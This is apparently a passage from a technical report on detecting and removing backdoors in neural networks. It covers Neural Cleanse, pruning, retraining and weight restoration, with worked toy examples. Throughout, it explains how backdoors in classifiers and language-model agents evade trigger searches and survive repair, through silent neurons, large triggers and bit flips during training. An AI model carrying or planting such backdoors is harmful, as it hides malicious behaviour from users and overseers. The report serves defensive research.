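Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) searches for the trigger of an image classifier without any prior information about it. Making a clean classifier label every image as a stop sign takes a large change to the images. If "stop sign" is the target of a backdoor, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works can't be larger than the trigger. Neural Cleanse estimates the smallest change for every class and looks for a class where it is unusually small.

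For each class, the method searches for a mask *m* and a pattern Δ. The mask gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1, which determines how far the pattern's colour replaces the original:

new pixel = (1 − *m*) × old pixel + *m* × Δ

The search tries to make this total as small as possible over a set of clean images:

classification error for the suspected target class + λ × |*m*|

The first part is small when the altered images end up in the suspected class. In the second part, |*m*| is the sum of all the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ is the weight given to that size. At each step, the optimiser calculates the gradient, which is how much a slight change to each mask value and colour would affect the total, and adjusts them all to lower the total. The method changes λ during the search so that the final pattern still sends more than 99% of the images to the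 suspected class.

This gives one mask size per class. Neural Cleanse then finds the median size and each class's distance from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD, and each class gets an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the index equivalent to a number of standard deviations when the sizes are normally distributed. The method flags any class with an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median.

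Suppose a ten-class model gives these mask sizes, in pixels:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 71 | 58 | 16 | 66 | 75 | 54 | 69 | 80 | 64 |
| Distance from median | 3 | 6 | 7 | 49 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| Anomaly index | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

The median size is 65 and the MAD is 6.5, so the index is the distance from the median divided by 9.64. Class 3 has an index of 5.1 and is the only class flagged. Its reconstructed pattern of about 16 pixels is the likely trigger.

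Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. All six had a class with an index above 3, and none of the clean versions had one above 2. But they tested few clean models, and the threshold of 2 isn't strict. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about one in five clean ten-class models would have a class flagged by chance, so the defender should look at the reconstructed pattern before drawing a conclusion.

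In four of the models, which had learned their backdoors from poisoned data, the reconstructed trigger looked similar to the real one and appeared in the same place. In the other two, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons and then retrained the network around them. For these models, the search found patterns in a different part of the image, at 9% and 16% of the real trigger's size. Neural Cleanse finds the easiest pattern that sets off the backdoor, which may differ from the attacker's trigger. This helps the defender when a backdoor neuron responds to more than its intended trigger.

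The search time depends mainly on the number of classes. For a face recogniser, the search took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics card, so all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours. Dropping unpromising classes early cut this to 1.3 hours.

### What the search assumes

Each part of the method relies on an assumption about the backdoor.

| Part of the method | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
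| Penalty on mask size | The trigger is small | On traffic signs, square triggers covering more than about a fifth of the image |
| Success on 99% of images | The trigger almost always works | Triggers that work less often, which force the search towards a larger mask |
| One pattern for all images | The trigger works on every class | Triggers that work only on images of one class |
| Comparison with the median | Few classes are targets | On traffic signs, backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 classes |
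| Following the gradient | Part of the trigger has part of the effect | Neurons that output exactly zero until the trigger is nearly complete |

In the ten-class example, if the trigger had a mask size of 48, class 3 would still have the smallest mask, but its index would be only 1.8, so the method wouldn't flag it. If five of the ten classes had 16-pixel triggers, the median and the MAD would shift so much that each of the five would have an index of 0.7.

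A defender can relax some of these assumptions. When too many classes were targets, Wang and colleagues found that the search still reconstructed the right triggers and only the outlier test failed. A person inspecting the patterns could therefore have recognised them. The defender can also look for triggers that work on a single class by running a separate search for every pair of source and target classes. This found such a backdoor in a digit classifier, but it multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

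### Neural Cleanse on edited classifiers

Hong and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse five times on each of several digit classifiers that they had backdoored by hand. When the trigger was a checkerboard larger than 12 by 12 pixels, Neural Cleanse flagged the models at most 10% of the time, and the triggers worked on over 98% of images. A 12 by 12 square covers 18% of the image, which is also the detection limit that Wang and colleagues had found for digit classifiers backdoored with poisoned data. Large triggers therefore defeat the method whether the backdoor was made by hand or by poisoning the data.

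Hong and colleagues could also avoid detection completely with an 8-by-8 trigger by letting the attack success rate fall to 93%. The search requires a 99% success rate, so it has to enlarge the mask until it also works on images where the real trigger fails. A defender could repeat the search with a lower threshold, such as 90%. Wang and colleagues found that detection didn't depend much on the exact threshold, but the backdoors in their tests worked at least 97% of the time. Lowering the threshold would also shrink the masks for clean classes, so the target class might not stand out any better.

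The data-free edit that DFBScanner detected in all 64 test networks poses a more basic problem. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports that it gets past six defences, including Neural Cleanse, even though its trigger works on every image. The first neuron on the backdoor's path outputs exactly zero unless part of the image almost matches the trigger.

In the toy backdoor described at the start, the neuron has a score of −3 and an output of 0 on a clean image. If the search changes a few pixels and the score rises to −2.9, the output is still 0 and no logit changes. The gradient through that neuron is zero, so the optimiser gets no sign that it is moving towards the trigger. A backdoor spread over many neurons is easier to find because some of them usually respond to part of the trigger.

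Cao and colleagues prove that a defence based only on these gradients gives the same result as it would on the clean network left after removing the backdoor neurons. However, the proof applies only to inputs that leave the first neuron at zero. Neural Cleanse tries many altered images, and if one activated the neuron, the gradient could lead to the trigger. Experiments by Cao and colleagues suggest that this rarely happens.

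There is less evidence on how well trigger searches detect single-bit edits. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes SoleFlip as "resilient to backdoor defenses", but a defender can't infer from this how often Neural Cleanse would flag it. SoleFlip and Li and colleagues' OneFlip attack normally change only the model's copy in memory, where a checksum would catch them much faster than a trigger search.

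### Searching among features instead of pixels

Some triggers, such as a slight warp or a colour filter, change every pixel, so they have no small mask. Penalising the number of changed pixels then steers the search away from them. FeatureRE (2022) and UNICORN (2023) were designed for backdoors like these.

FeatureRE splits the network in two at an inner layer. It searches for a transformation of the whole image that keeps the image looking much the same but makes the network classify it as the target class. It also requires some of the features at the inner layer to take nearly the same values for every transformed image. This requirement is based on the observation that triggered images in backdoored networks tend to share a few fixed feature values.

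UNICORN searches for a mask and pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but doesn't apply them directly to pixels. It learns a reversible transformation of images, applies the mask and pattern to the transformed image, and converts the result back. A colour filter that alters every pixel may be a small change under the right transformation, so the same search can cover patches, filters and warps.

A sparse edit should fit FeatureRE's assumption well, because in the toy backdoor every triggered image gives the edited neuron a high output, whatever else the image shows. But both methods still follow gradients from the output back to the image, so a neuron that stays at exactly zero could defeat them too. Cao and colleagues tried neither method among their six defences, and both came out after Hong and colleagues' attack. Their published successes are against backdoors created by training, and how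 well they would work on sparse edits is an open question.

A detector can also disturb the network itself. *BAN detecting backdoors activated by adversarial neuron noise* (2024) describes one that changes a model's weights in the way that most increases its errors, which tends to activate any backdoor. Its average detection rate was 9.99% higher than that of the best earlier feature-based method. Zeng and colleagues also mention a 2019 method that stimulates neurons directly to see whether any of them reveals a backdoor. In the toy network, forcing the edited neuron's output to 5 would raise the target's logit by 10 on any image, with no need to find the trigger first. Stimulating neurons seems promising for detecting edits to one or a few of them because it avoids the zero gradient, but it would have to be tested on such edits.

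### Why the search is harder for language models

Neural Cleanse can make a pixel slightly brighter and calculate whether that helps it find a trigger. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because no token is halfway between "cat" and "dog". A search can adjust the numbers in a token's embedding instead, but the result may not correspond to any real token. Trying every possibility works only for very short triggers. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives 150,000 possible one-token triggers and 22.5 billion two-token triggers.

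The defender doesn't know the payload either. Neural Cleanse can try every target class of a ten-class image classifier, but a seven-token payload has about 10³⁶ possibilities. The defender can guess at likely payloads, such as download commands, but a clean language model will also write a download command when asked for one. A search for inputs that produce the command will therefore succeed whether or not the model has a backdoor. A trigger is suspicious because nothing in the input justifies the output, and that is much harder to measure than the size of a mask.

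Finally, a trigger's effect depends on where it appears. Zeng and colleagues note that trigger reconstruction usually looks for a small pattern that forces a fixed class, whereas a Lazarus trigger is part of a longer context and its payload is an action that the model writes token by token. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, the section sign works when it stands alone directly after "Sentiment:" at the end of the prompt, but it has very little effect inside the review. A search could therefore try the right token in the wrong place and find nothing.

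Running an agent is sometimes enough to set off the backdoor. For triggers that appear later in an agent's work, Zeng and colleagues chose strings that already occurred in roughly half of the recorded runs. Running ten typical tasks in an isolated environment and logging the commands would almost certainly have revealed the payload. A real attacker would probably choose something rarer, such as the name of one company's server. If a trigger comes up in one task out of 1,000, a tester must run about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it, and a server name that exists only inside the victim's company may never come up in testing.

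### Trying likely triggers

Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, keeps the search manageable by trying only unusual tokens and treating any dangerous request as a possible payload. It inserts each token's ID into the prompt instead of typing the token as text, which the model's tokenizer might split differently.

The scanner's results also depended on context. It missed the payloads in the edited Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 models when it tested candidate tokens on their own. It found them after Tanveer added more special tokens to the list and inserted the tokens into longer prompts. In another edited Llama model, it found a trigger that was a reserved token, a spare vocabulary entry that ordinary text never uses. Reserved tokens help an attacker avoid accidental activation, but they are also among the easiest tokens for a defender to list.

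Tanveer tried another approach that needs no candidate triggers. A model trained on poisoned examples may have memorised some of them, so sampling enough text from it can reveal the payload. In 39 samples from a Llama model with a backdoor from poisoned data, the payload appeared 31 times, but the trigger never appeared. In 39 samples from a version with a backdoor edited directly into its feed-forward weights, neither appeared. Tanveer tested only one model of each kind, so the result is only an indication, but the difference makes sense because the direct edit involved no poisoned examples to memorise.

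### Testing near misses, one class at a time

A defender can also look for inputs that set off a backdoor by accident. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested their edited models on the exact trigger and on five other versions of each review. Only the exact trigger was supposed to change the answer. The other versions were the plain review, the review with a section sign inside the text, and the review ending with a doubled sign, two signs separated by a space, or a sign followed by a full stop.

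They also counted errors on positive and negative reviews separately, because overall accuracy can hide a change. On ordinary reviews of the kind not used for editing, the edited Llama models misclassified about 15 more of the roughly 2,000 positive reviews than the original did, and about 11 fewer of a similar number of negative reviews. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, although an average of 46.5 individual answers had changed.

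Near misses had a larger effect. The table shows the increase in errors for each model's worst combination of near miss and class, averaged over the nine models in each row.

| Reviews used to make the edit | Reviews used to test it | Attack success | Worst increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb films | IMDb films | 98.6% | 3.7 points |
| IMDb films | Yelp businesses | 98.1% | 3.1 points |
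| Yelp businesses | Yelp businesses | 99.8% | 3.6 points |
| Yelp businesses | IMDb films | 97.0% | 9.9 points |

The film reviews are longer and use a richer vocabulary. An edit fitted to the shorter, more uniform business reviews is worse at separating the trigger from its near misses in more varied text, so a defender should test on broader text than the attacker probably used. These errors remained after DeepSeek Flash had revised nearly all its edits to reduce them. Its first attempts raised errors on near misses by 25 to 55 points, so a less careful edit would be much easier to notice.

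Liu, Xu and colleagues measured these changes against the original models and already knew the trigger. A defender who has neither the original model nor the trigger could run the same reviews with and without an added string and count how many answers change in each direction. Adding the section sign changed the answer to negative for at most about 5% of positive reviews in the unedited models, compared with around 99% after editing. With only two possible answers and a short trigger, a defender could practically try even the whole vocabulary. Testing each of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens on 20 positive reviews would take about 2.6 million short classifications. Each token would have to go at the end of the prompt.

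This search is easier when inputs similar to the trigger also set off the backdoor, because the defender doesn't have to find the exact trigger. The single-neuron edit to Llama raised errors on similar inputs by at most 0.05 points, so a defender would have to try the exact trigger. However, this edit should be one of the easier ones to spot in the weights.

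## Removing a backdoor by pruning and retraining

A defender can try to remove a suspected backdoor without knowing its trigger or location, and without a trusted copy of the model. The standard method is to prune the model by switching off neurons that seem unnecessary on clean data, then retrain (fine-tune) the remaining weights on clean data. Both steps depend on how the backdoor's neurons behave on clean data, but an attacker who edits weights directly can largely choose that behaviour.

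### Fine-pruning step by step

Liu and colleagues introduced this combination in 2018 and called it fine-pruning. The defender works through four steps:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average and measure accuracy again.
3. Repeat until accuracy falls below a limit set in advance.
4. Retrain the pruned network on clean data at a low learning rate, starting from its current weights.

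Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, where removing a neuron removes the whole output of one filter. Pruning a late layer affects the network's behaviour more than pruning an early one.

Pruning first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes neither accuracy nor attack success. It then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, so attack success falls while accuracy holds steady. Finally, it removes neurons the network uses for clean inputs, accuracy drops, and the defender stops. The defender sees only the accuracy, so they can't tell when the backdoor is gone. In the original tests, the backdoors failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed, so cautiously removing a tenth of them would probably have had no effect on the backdoors.

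The tests covered three networks with backdoors from poisoned data: the face recogniser with the sunglasses trigger, a recogniser of spoken digits, and a traffic-sign detector. Pruning alone cut attack success to 0%, 13% and 35% respectively, and lowered accuracy by about 4%.

Liu and colleagues then built a second set of backdoors to defeat pruning. In these networks, clean and triggered inputs activate the same few neurons, and the many silent neurons are decoys that a defender removes first. In the face recogniser, pruning did not affect this kind of backdoor until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-pruning includes retraining after pruning because retraining can change neurons that clean inputs activate.

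| Network | Type of backdoor | Attack success, no repair | After retraining only | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Built to defeat pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits | Built to defeat pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Built to defeat pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

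Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points and sometimes raised it. The traffic-sign attack is the hardest to suppress because any wrong answer counts as a success. Retraining took a few minutes for these networks.

These results depended heavily on how the attacker had trained the network. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) tried fine-pruning, which Garg had helped to invent, on nine newly poisoned models. It brought attack success below 20% for only one of them. The nine included another face recogniser with a sunglasses trigger, trained with different settings but not designed to resist pruning. Fine-pruning reduced attack success on this model only from 99.98% to 95.97%, because clean faces also activated the backdoor's neurons.

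### What each step does to the toy neuron

The toy backdoor from the start of the report shows what each step contributes. Its neuron outputs 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones. The neuron's outgoing weight is 2, so on triggered images it adds 10 to the target class's logit. Any addition above 4 changes the answer.

This neuron's average activation on clean images is 0, so it is among the first that pruning removes, and removing it does not reduce accuracy on those images.

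Retraining alone doesn't affect it. For one image, the training step changes the outgoing weight by

−(learning rate) × (error at the target logit) × (neuron's activation)

The error is the probability the model assigns to the target class minus the correct value, which is 1 for images of that class and 0 for all others. The neuron's activation is 0 on every clean image, so its outgoing weight doesn't change, however large the error is. The incoming weights and the bias don't change either, because their updates are multiplied by the slope of ReLU, which is 0 when the neuron's score is negative.

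Weight decay, a training option that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, affects the neuron only slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies the weight by 0.999995, so after 10,000 steps it has fallen by about 5%, from 2 to 1.90. The backdoor stops working when the weight reaches 0.8, which would take about 183,000 steps. If the incoming weights and bias shrink at the same rate, the backdoor would stop working after about 92,000.

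A defender who has 2,500 clean images and trains in batches of 128 takes 20 steps per pass through the data, so 92,000 steps would take 4,600 passes. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can reduce this about tenfold, to 460 passes, but that is still far more than a normal repair uses.

Retraining works much better when the data includes the trigger with correct labels. The neuron's activation is then 5 and the error is close to 1, so the outgoing weight would fall below 0.8 in about 28 steps. A defender who has reconstructed a trigger can add it to clean images and retrain on the result. Veldanda and Garg tested this with triggers from Neural Cleanse and reduced attack success to below 20% on three of their nine models. For two of those three, they had to specify the target class.

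Real networks are more complicated than the toy example because retraining also changes earlier layers. The trigger may then activate the neuron less, or clean images may start to activate it. Retraining alone completely removed the backdoor from Liu and colleagues' face recogniser, which couldn't have happened if the backdoor had depended on a neuron that clean images never activated and nothing else had changed.

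### Neurons that clean images also activate

Suppose the toy neuron outputs 1 instead of 0 on clean images of other classes. It adds 2 to the target logit on those images, which cuts the correct class's lead from 4 to 2. If these are the only two classes, the model gives the target a probability of about 12%, and retraining lowers the outgoing weight to reduce that error. Without momentum or weight decay, and if only this weight changed, the backdoor would fail after about 1,800 steps. Weight decay would take about 100 times as long with the silent neuron.

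Pruning may no longer help, though. The defender would now prune any useful neuron with an average activation below 1 before this one, so accuracy may fall to the defender's limit before this neuron is pruned.

In another variation, the neuron responds to both the trigger and clean images of the target class. A higher target logit is correct for those clean images, so the error is negative and retraining raises the outgoing weight. Pruning is also likely to leave the neuron in place because it is active and useful. A backdoor can therefore survive both steps if it uses neurons that also respond to the target class.

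### Fine-pruning on edited classifiers

The best evidence on edited models comes from Hong and colleagues, who designed their edit to withstand both pruning and retraining. The altered filters respond to clean images, so pruning the least active filters first doesn't remove them early. In the fully connected layers, the altered neurons just before the output are nearly inactive on clean images, so retraining barely changes them.

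Hong and colleagues fine-pruned classifiers for SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) until accuracy had fallen by 5%.

| Dataset and trigger | Edited model, before | Edited model, after | Poisoned model, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, checkerboard | 100% | 96% | 69% |
| House numbers, random pattern | 99% | 89% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, plain square | 99% | 90% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 97% | 84% | 93% |
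| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 96% | 82% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 100% | 81% | 98% |

Fine-pruning failed on both kinds of backdoor. Afterwards, the backdoors still had a success rate of 81% to 96% in the edited models and 69% to 98% in the poisoned ones. The edits survived better than the poisoned backdoors on house numbers, but on CIFAR-10 their success rate was lower with every trigger, by 5 to 17 points, so the results don't show that edits are generally harder to remove. By TrojAI's fidelity formula, the most successful repair of an edited model, on the watermark trigger, scores about 0.18, compared with 0.97 for Liu and colleagues' repair of the ordinary backdoor in their spoken-digit recogniser.

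The defence in this test pruned only convolutional filters, but the nearly silent neurons were in the fully connected part. The toy example suggests that pruning the layer just before the output, based on activation on clean inputs, would remove those neurons early with little loss of accuracy. This is an obvious addition to the method, but it would need testing on these edits.

Retraining alone was even less effective. After five passes over the test data, the backdoor still had a success rate of 88% to 100% in the edited models, compared with 82% to 100% in the poisoned ones. The edited backdoor was weaker than the poisoned one in only one of twelve comparisons, the CIFAR-10 watermark (92% against 96%). Retraining often restored an edited model's accuracy to its level before the edit, so a defender who judged the repair by accuracy would have seen an improvement even though the backdoor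 still worked.

Hong and colleagues expect retraining to remove any backdoor eventually, because enough retraining amounts to training from scratch. If the backdoor uses a silent neuron, removal could take thousands of passes.

### Data-free edits and single-bit flips

Like the toy neuron, the first neuron in the edit from Cao and colleagues' *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* does not activate on clean images, so retraining on them should leave it unchanged. Cao and colleagues call the backdoor "provably undetectable and unremovable" by various defences under mild assumptions.

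In principle, pruning should still be able to remove this backdoor, because neurons that output zero on all clean images are among the first to be pruned. But the defender has to prune a layer where the backdoor uses such a neuron, and the original fine-pruning method prunes only one layer. Since this backdoor passes through one neuron in every layer before the last, a more thorough defender could prune all those layers, removing every neuron that outputs zero on all the clean images. This wouldn't reduce accuracy on those images, but it could on rare inputs that the clean set doesn't represent.

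OneFlip, a single-bit attack by Li, Meng and colleagues, changes one weight in the last layer but not the neuron that feeds it. To prune the backdoor, the defender would have to remove that neuron, which was trained normally and could be anywhere in the pruning order. Retraining can change the flipped weight if clean images activate the neuron. But in the published example the flip lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, so retraining on clean images may do little to reverse it.

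Li, Meng and colleagues call OneFlip "resilient to backdoor defenses", and *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* uses the same phrase for SoleFlip. A defender can't tell from this phrase how many triggered images would still activate the backdoor after retraining. Timing matters more for both attacks, because the bit normally flips after any retraining has finished. Reloading a clean model file then reverses the flip.

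### Bit flips during the victim's own retraining

Reloading doesn't help if the bits flip while the victim is still training the model. In *DeepVenom*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues describe an attack on users who take a clean public model and retrain all its weights on clean data for a new task. The attacker runs a program on the same machine that uses Rowhammer to flip bits in the weights during training. The victim then saves the result as an ordinary trained model.

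A single round of bit flips isn't enough for the backdoor to survive further training. In the convolutional networks, the first round raised attack success above 97%, but the backdoor weakened as training continued. The attacker then flipped more bits, often only one or two at a time, and the backdoor tended to last longer after each round. The attacks took 11 to 49 flips in total. Across five combinations of network and dataset, the final models had an average attack success rate of 97.8%, and clean accuracy changed by less than 0.4 percentage points.

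More retraining with the same settings lowered attack success by only 1.3%, after ten extra passes for a CIFAR-10 classifier and one for a vision transformer. One likely reason is that the attack makes triggered images activate the same inner neurons as clean images of the target class. As in the last toy example, the model needs those neurons to classify clean images, so retraining on clean data does little to change them.

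The victim's training settings made more difference. With the optimiser the attacker expected, the backdoor's average success rate was 98.7% at the lowest learning rate tested and 85.5% at a learning rate five times higher. Across all the optimisers and learning rates tested, the lowest success rate was 58%, for a house-number classifier trained with a different optimiser. A defender could therefore try retraining with a higher learning rate than usual, though a backdoor that works 58% of the time is still serious.

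Cai and colleagues carried out the full attack on models training on ordinary processors. For a graphics card, they only simulated the flips in software, with similar success. The attack also depends on knowing some of the victim's data. It succeeded 97.8% of the time on the CIFAR-10 classifier with 5% of the training data, but 47.8% of the time with 1%.

For this attack, repeating the training is safer than repairing the finished model. The base model and training data are clean, so the victim can start again from them on a machine that nobody else can use. Comparing the finished model with its base is less helpful because retraining has changed all the weights.

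### Later rules for choosing what to prune

Fine-pruning selects neurons only because they are quiet. Researchers have since proposed other signs that a neuron belongs to a backdoor.

Adversarial neuron pruning makes the small weight changes that most increase the network's errors on clean data, then removes the neurons most sensitive to those changes. This works well for neurons that are close to activating on clean images. It could miss the toy neuron, which fine-pruning would remove at once, because raising that neuron's score from −3 to −2 doesn't affect any output.

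Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) uses no data and removes channels with an unusually high upper bound on their sensitivity. For a single ReLU neuron, this bound is the norm of its incoming weights, so even an inactive neuron can have a high bound. CLP wouldn't detect a change to outgoing weights alone, such as OneFlip's.

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, look for filters whose contribution to accuracy doesn't match the size of their weights. In a clean network, filters with larger weights tend to contribute more to accuracy. A backdoor filter can have large weights but contribute little, because some of those weights serve only the backdoor.

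MNP first trains a copy of the network to do badly on clean data, which shrinks the ordinary filters and makes the backdoor ones stand out. It then searches for filters that it can scale down without hurting accuracy, with a larger reward for scaling down large ones. It also searches the original network for filters that accuracy depends on, to avoid removing them. MNP combines the two results into a score for each filter and removes the 30 filters with the lowest scores.

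Li, Jiang and Yi compared these rules on ten backdoor attacks against CIFAR-10 classifiers. The defender had 500 clean images for every rule except CLP, which needs none.

| Repair | Average attack success | Highest attack success | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 60.2% | 98.0% | 84.4% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 14.3% | 77.4% | 89.9% |
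| CLP | 21.4% | 65.9% | 88.5% |
| MNP | 4.0% | 20.4% | 92.2% |

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 8.5 points here and still left most of the backdoors usable. This may be partly because retraining on only 500 images can't easily restore what pruning removes. MNP did best, but its inventors ran the comparison. It also did worse when the attacker had poisoned 250 training images instead of 5,000. The attack success rate after MNP was then 10.4% instead of 0.5%, and accuracy fell by 6.6 points instead of 0.3.

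The attacker created all ten backdoors through training, so these figures aren't direct evidence about sparse edits. MNP's basic idea should suit an edited neuron with large incoming weights and no effect on clean accuracy. It seems less likely to work against Hong and colleagues' filters, because their individual weights stay within the layer's normal range. It also has no obvious way to remove a single altered weight in the last layer.

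*Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024) describes a repair that needs no clean data. It trains the network to do badly on random noise and finds the neurons whose weights change most. These tend to be the ones that change most when a network unlearns poisoned data. The method prunes them, then merges the pruned network with the original to recover accuracy.

The paper reports success against every attack tested, but it divides backdoor attacks into those that poison the data and those that control the training, and a direct edit fits neither category. The merging step is also risky for sparse edits because it restores part of what pruning removed. Averaging the toy network with a version lacking the backdoor neuron would halve the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, so the neuron would add 2.5 to the target logit instead of 10, too little to change the answer. But an edit that originally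 added 20 would still add 5 and keep working.

### What is known about language models

There is much less evidence on language models. Tanveer tested a simplified form of fine-pruning that sets the least active rows of weights to zero without retraining the model. Four of the tested models had produced the exact payload before pruning.

| Edited model | Payload score after 1% pruning | Meaning |
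|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.0 | Exact payload |
| GPT-2 | 0.5 | Beginning of the payload |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 | A few matching tokens, in the wrong place |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.0 | No match |

The scores measure how closely one output matches the payload, so 0.5 doesn't mean the backdoor works half the time. The exact payload survived 1% pruning only in Phi-2, and it was gone when Tanveer pruned 5%. These results are encouraging, but they come from single outputs and don't show whether the pruned models kept their ordinary abilities. This matters because pruning can suppress a payload by damaging the model so much that it can't write properly.

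The Phi-2 edit is hard to remove by pruning because it changes the embedding and the output projection instead of feed-forward neurons. It may also be hard to remove by retraining. A token's row in the embedding gets no gradient from text that doesn't contain the token, so if the trigger token is rare, its altered row may never change. But every training step adjusts the output scores of all tokens, so retraining could weaken the edit to the output projection even if the trigger never appears.

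Lazarus looks much more suitable for removal by pruning because it rewrites neurons that the model hardly uses. Zeng and colleagues call these neurons candidates for fine-pruning, but note that this doesn't show that a given pruning rule would remove the payload. They don't report testing removal.

Switching off 128 neurons in the last layer had little effect on two of the unedited models, and 128 is about 1% of the layer in Nemotron. If the seven edited neurons are still among the least active 1%, a defender could remove them all with little harm to the model. Removing even one might be enough, since each neuron promotes one token and a command with a missing token usually fails. But the model could sometimes supply the missing token itself, especially near the end of a familiar command.

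It is unclear whether the edited neurons stay that inactive. Zeng and colleagues choose the neurons whose removal changes the predictions least, while fine-pruning ranks neurons by activation. A fairly active neuron can still have little effect if its outgoing weights are small. Activations in these models can also be negative, so a defender should rank neurons by average absolute activation. Otherwise, a neuron with strongly negative activations would be ranked as the least active in the layer.

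Retraining is more likely to remove the backdoor here than with the toy neuron, because the activation function in these models rarely outputs exactly zero. In the worked example of an edited neuron, the activation on ordinary input was 0.17, so its weights would still get a small gradient. Many developers retrain language models with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so a small but consistent gradient can still move a weight a long way. But if the neuron causes almost no errors on ordinary text, the gradient may have no consistent direction, and the weights may only fluctuate slightly.

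The choice of retraining text could matter more than the amount. Some Lazarus triggers are ordinary strings such as "django". If the retraining examples include the trigger followed by normal behaviour, the edited neurons activate strongly and the error is large, so retraining directly teaches the model not to produce the payload. A defender without a suspected trigger can improve the odds of including it by using varied examples of real agent work, but that won't help if the trigger is a private server name that never occurs in them.

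Pruning is least promising for rank-one edits, such as most of those in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* and those made by the knowledge-editing approach behind BadEdit. These edits can slightly change the contribution of every neuron in a layer. Removing the least active 10% of neurons would remove at most a small part of the change, because those neurons contribute least. Ordinary text activates many of the affected neurons, so retraining on it can change the edited weights, but retraining will correct little if the edit causes few errors on that text.

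*Pruning and Malicious Injection* (2025) argues more generally that pruning single neurons has limited effect in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because they spread information across many redundant neurons. It also reports that its own backdoor, which an attacker can add to a transformer without retraining, withstands fine-pruning. Redundancy is a good reason to expect pruning to fail against a backdoor that is also spread across many neurons, but it applies less well to Lazarus, where each payload token may depend on a single neuron.

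A direct test on Lazarus would be fairly simple because Zeng and colleagues already have 114 edited models with known triggers. A researcher could prune 1%, 5% and 10% of the last feed-forward layer in each model, with and without retraining, and measure how often the full payload appears and how well the model does on ordinary agent tasks.

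## Undoing an edit directly, and checking that a repair worked

Pruning and retraining work only if the backdoor's neurons behave in the way the method relies on. A defender with a trusted copy of the model can avoid that uncertainty by restoring the original weights. Overwriting the whole model removes any edit that isn't in the trusted copy, and a matching digest confirms that the two copies are identical.

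If someone has retrained the model since the trusted copy was saved, overwriting all the weights with that copy also discards the retraining. The defender can instead restore only the suspicious weights. For the seven-neuron Lazarus edit, that means restoring 21 lists of weights, which discards only those seven neurons' retraining. This works only if the defender has found the right weights, and a method that finds the trigger, such as Khilar's, may not find them.

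Edits stored in a separate module, such as a LoRA adapter, are easier to undo because removing the module removes the edit (*Has this Fact been Edited?*, 2024).

A defender can't restore a clean version of the model if none exists, for instance because an insider edited the model before its first release. Restoring also doesn't last if the attacker can still change the weights. If repeating a set of bit flips takes ten minutes, reloading the model every hour leaves the backdoor active for 50 minutes of each hour, so the defender has to cut off the attacker's access first.

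### Noise, clipping and lower precision

Without a trusted copy of the model, a defender can alter weights throughout the model, hoping to disable the backdoor before seriously harming normal performance. Adding random noise could erase an edit made of many tiny changes. If the edit instead made a few very large changes, clipping could remove it by reducing any weight whose size exceeds a set limit to that limit. Neither method requires knowing the trigger.

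Hong and colleagues tried both on their edited image classifiers. They increased the disturbance until accuracy fell by 5%, then measured how often the backdoor still worked.

| Repair | Settings tried | Attack success at a 5% loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Standard deviation from 0.01 to 5 | 98–100% |
| Clipping | Limit from 10% to 100% of the model's largest weight | 86–100% |

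The paper's main text gives "over 98%" for both repairs, but its detailed results show that clipping weakened some of the backdoors more than this figure suggests. Still, neither repair came close to removing any of them.

Hong and colleagues expect these repairs to work better on earlier attacks, which either made small, noise-like changes to many weights or greatly enlarged a few, as *TBT* does. Hong and colleagues' own edits fall between the two. They report results only for those edits, so their expectation about earlier attacks is based more on reasoning than on a direct comparison.

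The toy backdoor shows why noise can fail. The correct class leads by 4 on a clean image, while the target class leads by 6 on a triggered one. As the noise gets stronger, it would usually overturn many correct answers before it overturned the backdoor's lead.

Clipping can also leave too much of an edit in place. In the OneFlip example, one bit flip raised a weight from 0.107 to 1.707. Clipping at 1, near the top of the usual range, would still leave more than half of that increase. Setting the outlier to zero would remove the whole increase, but would also lose the original value of that one weight out of 5,120.

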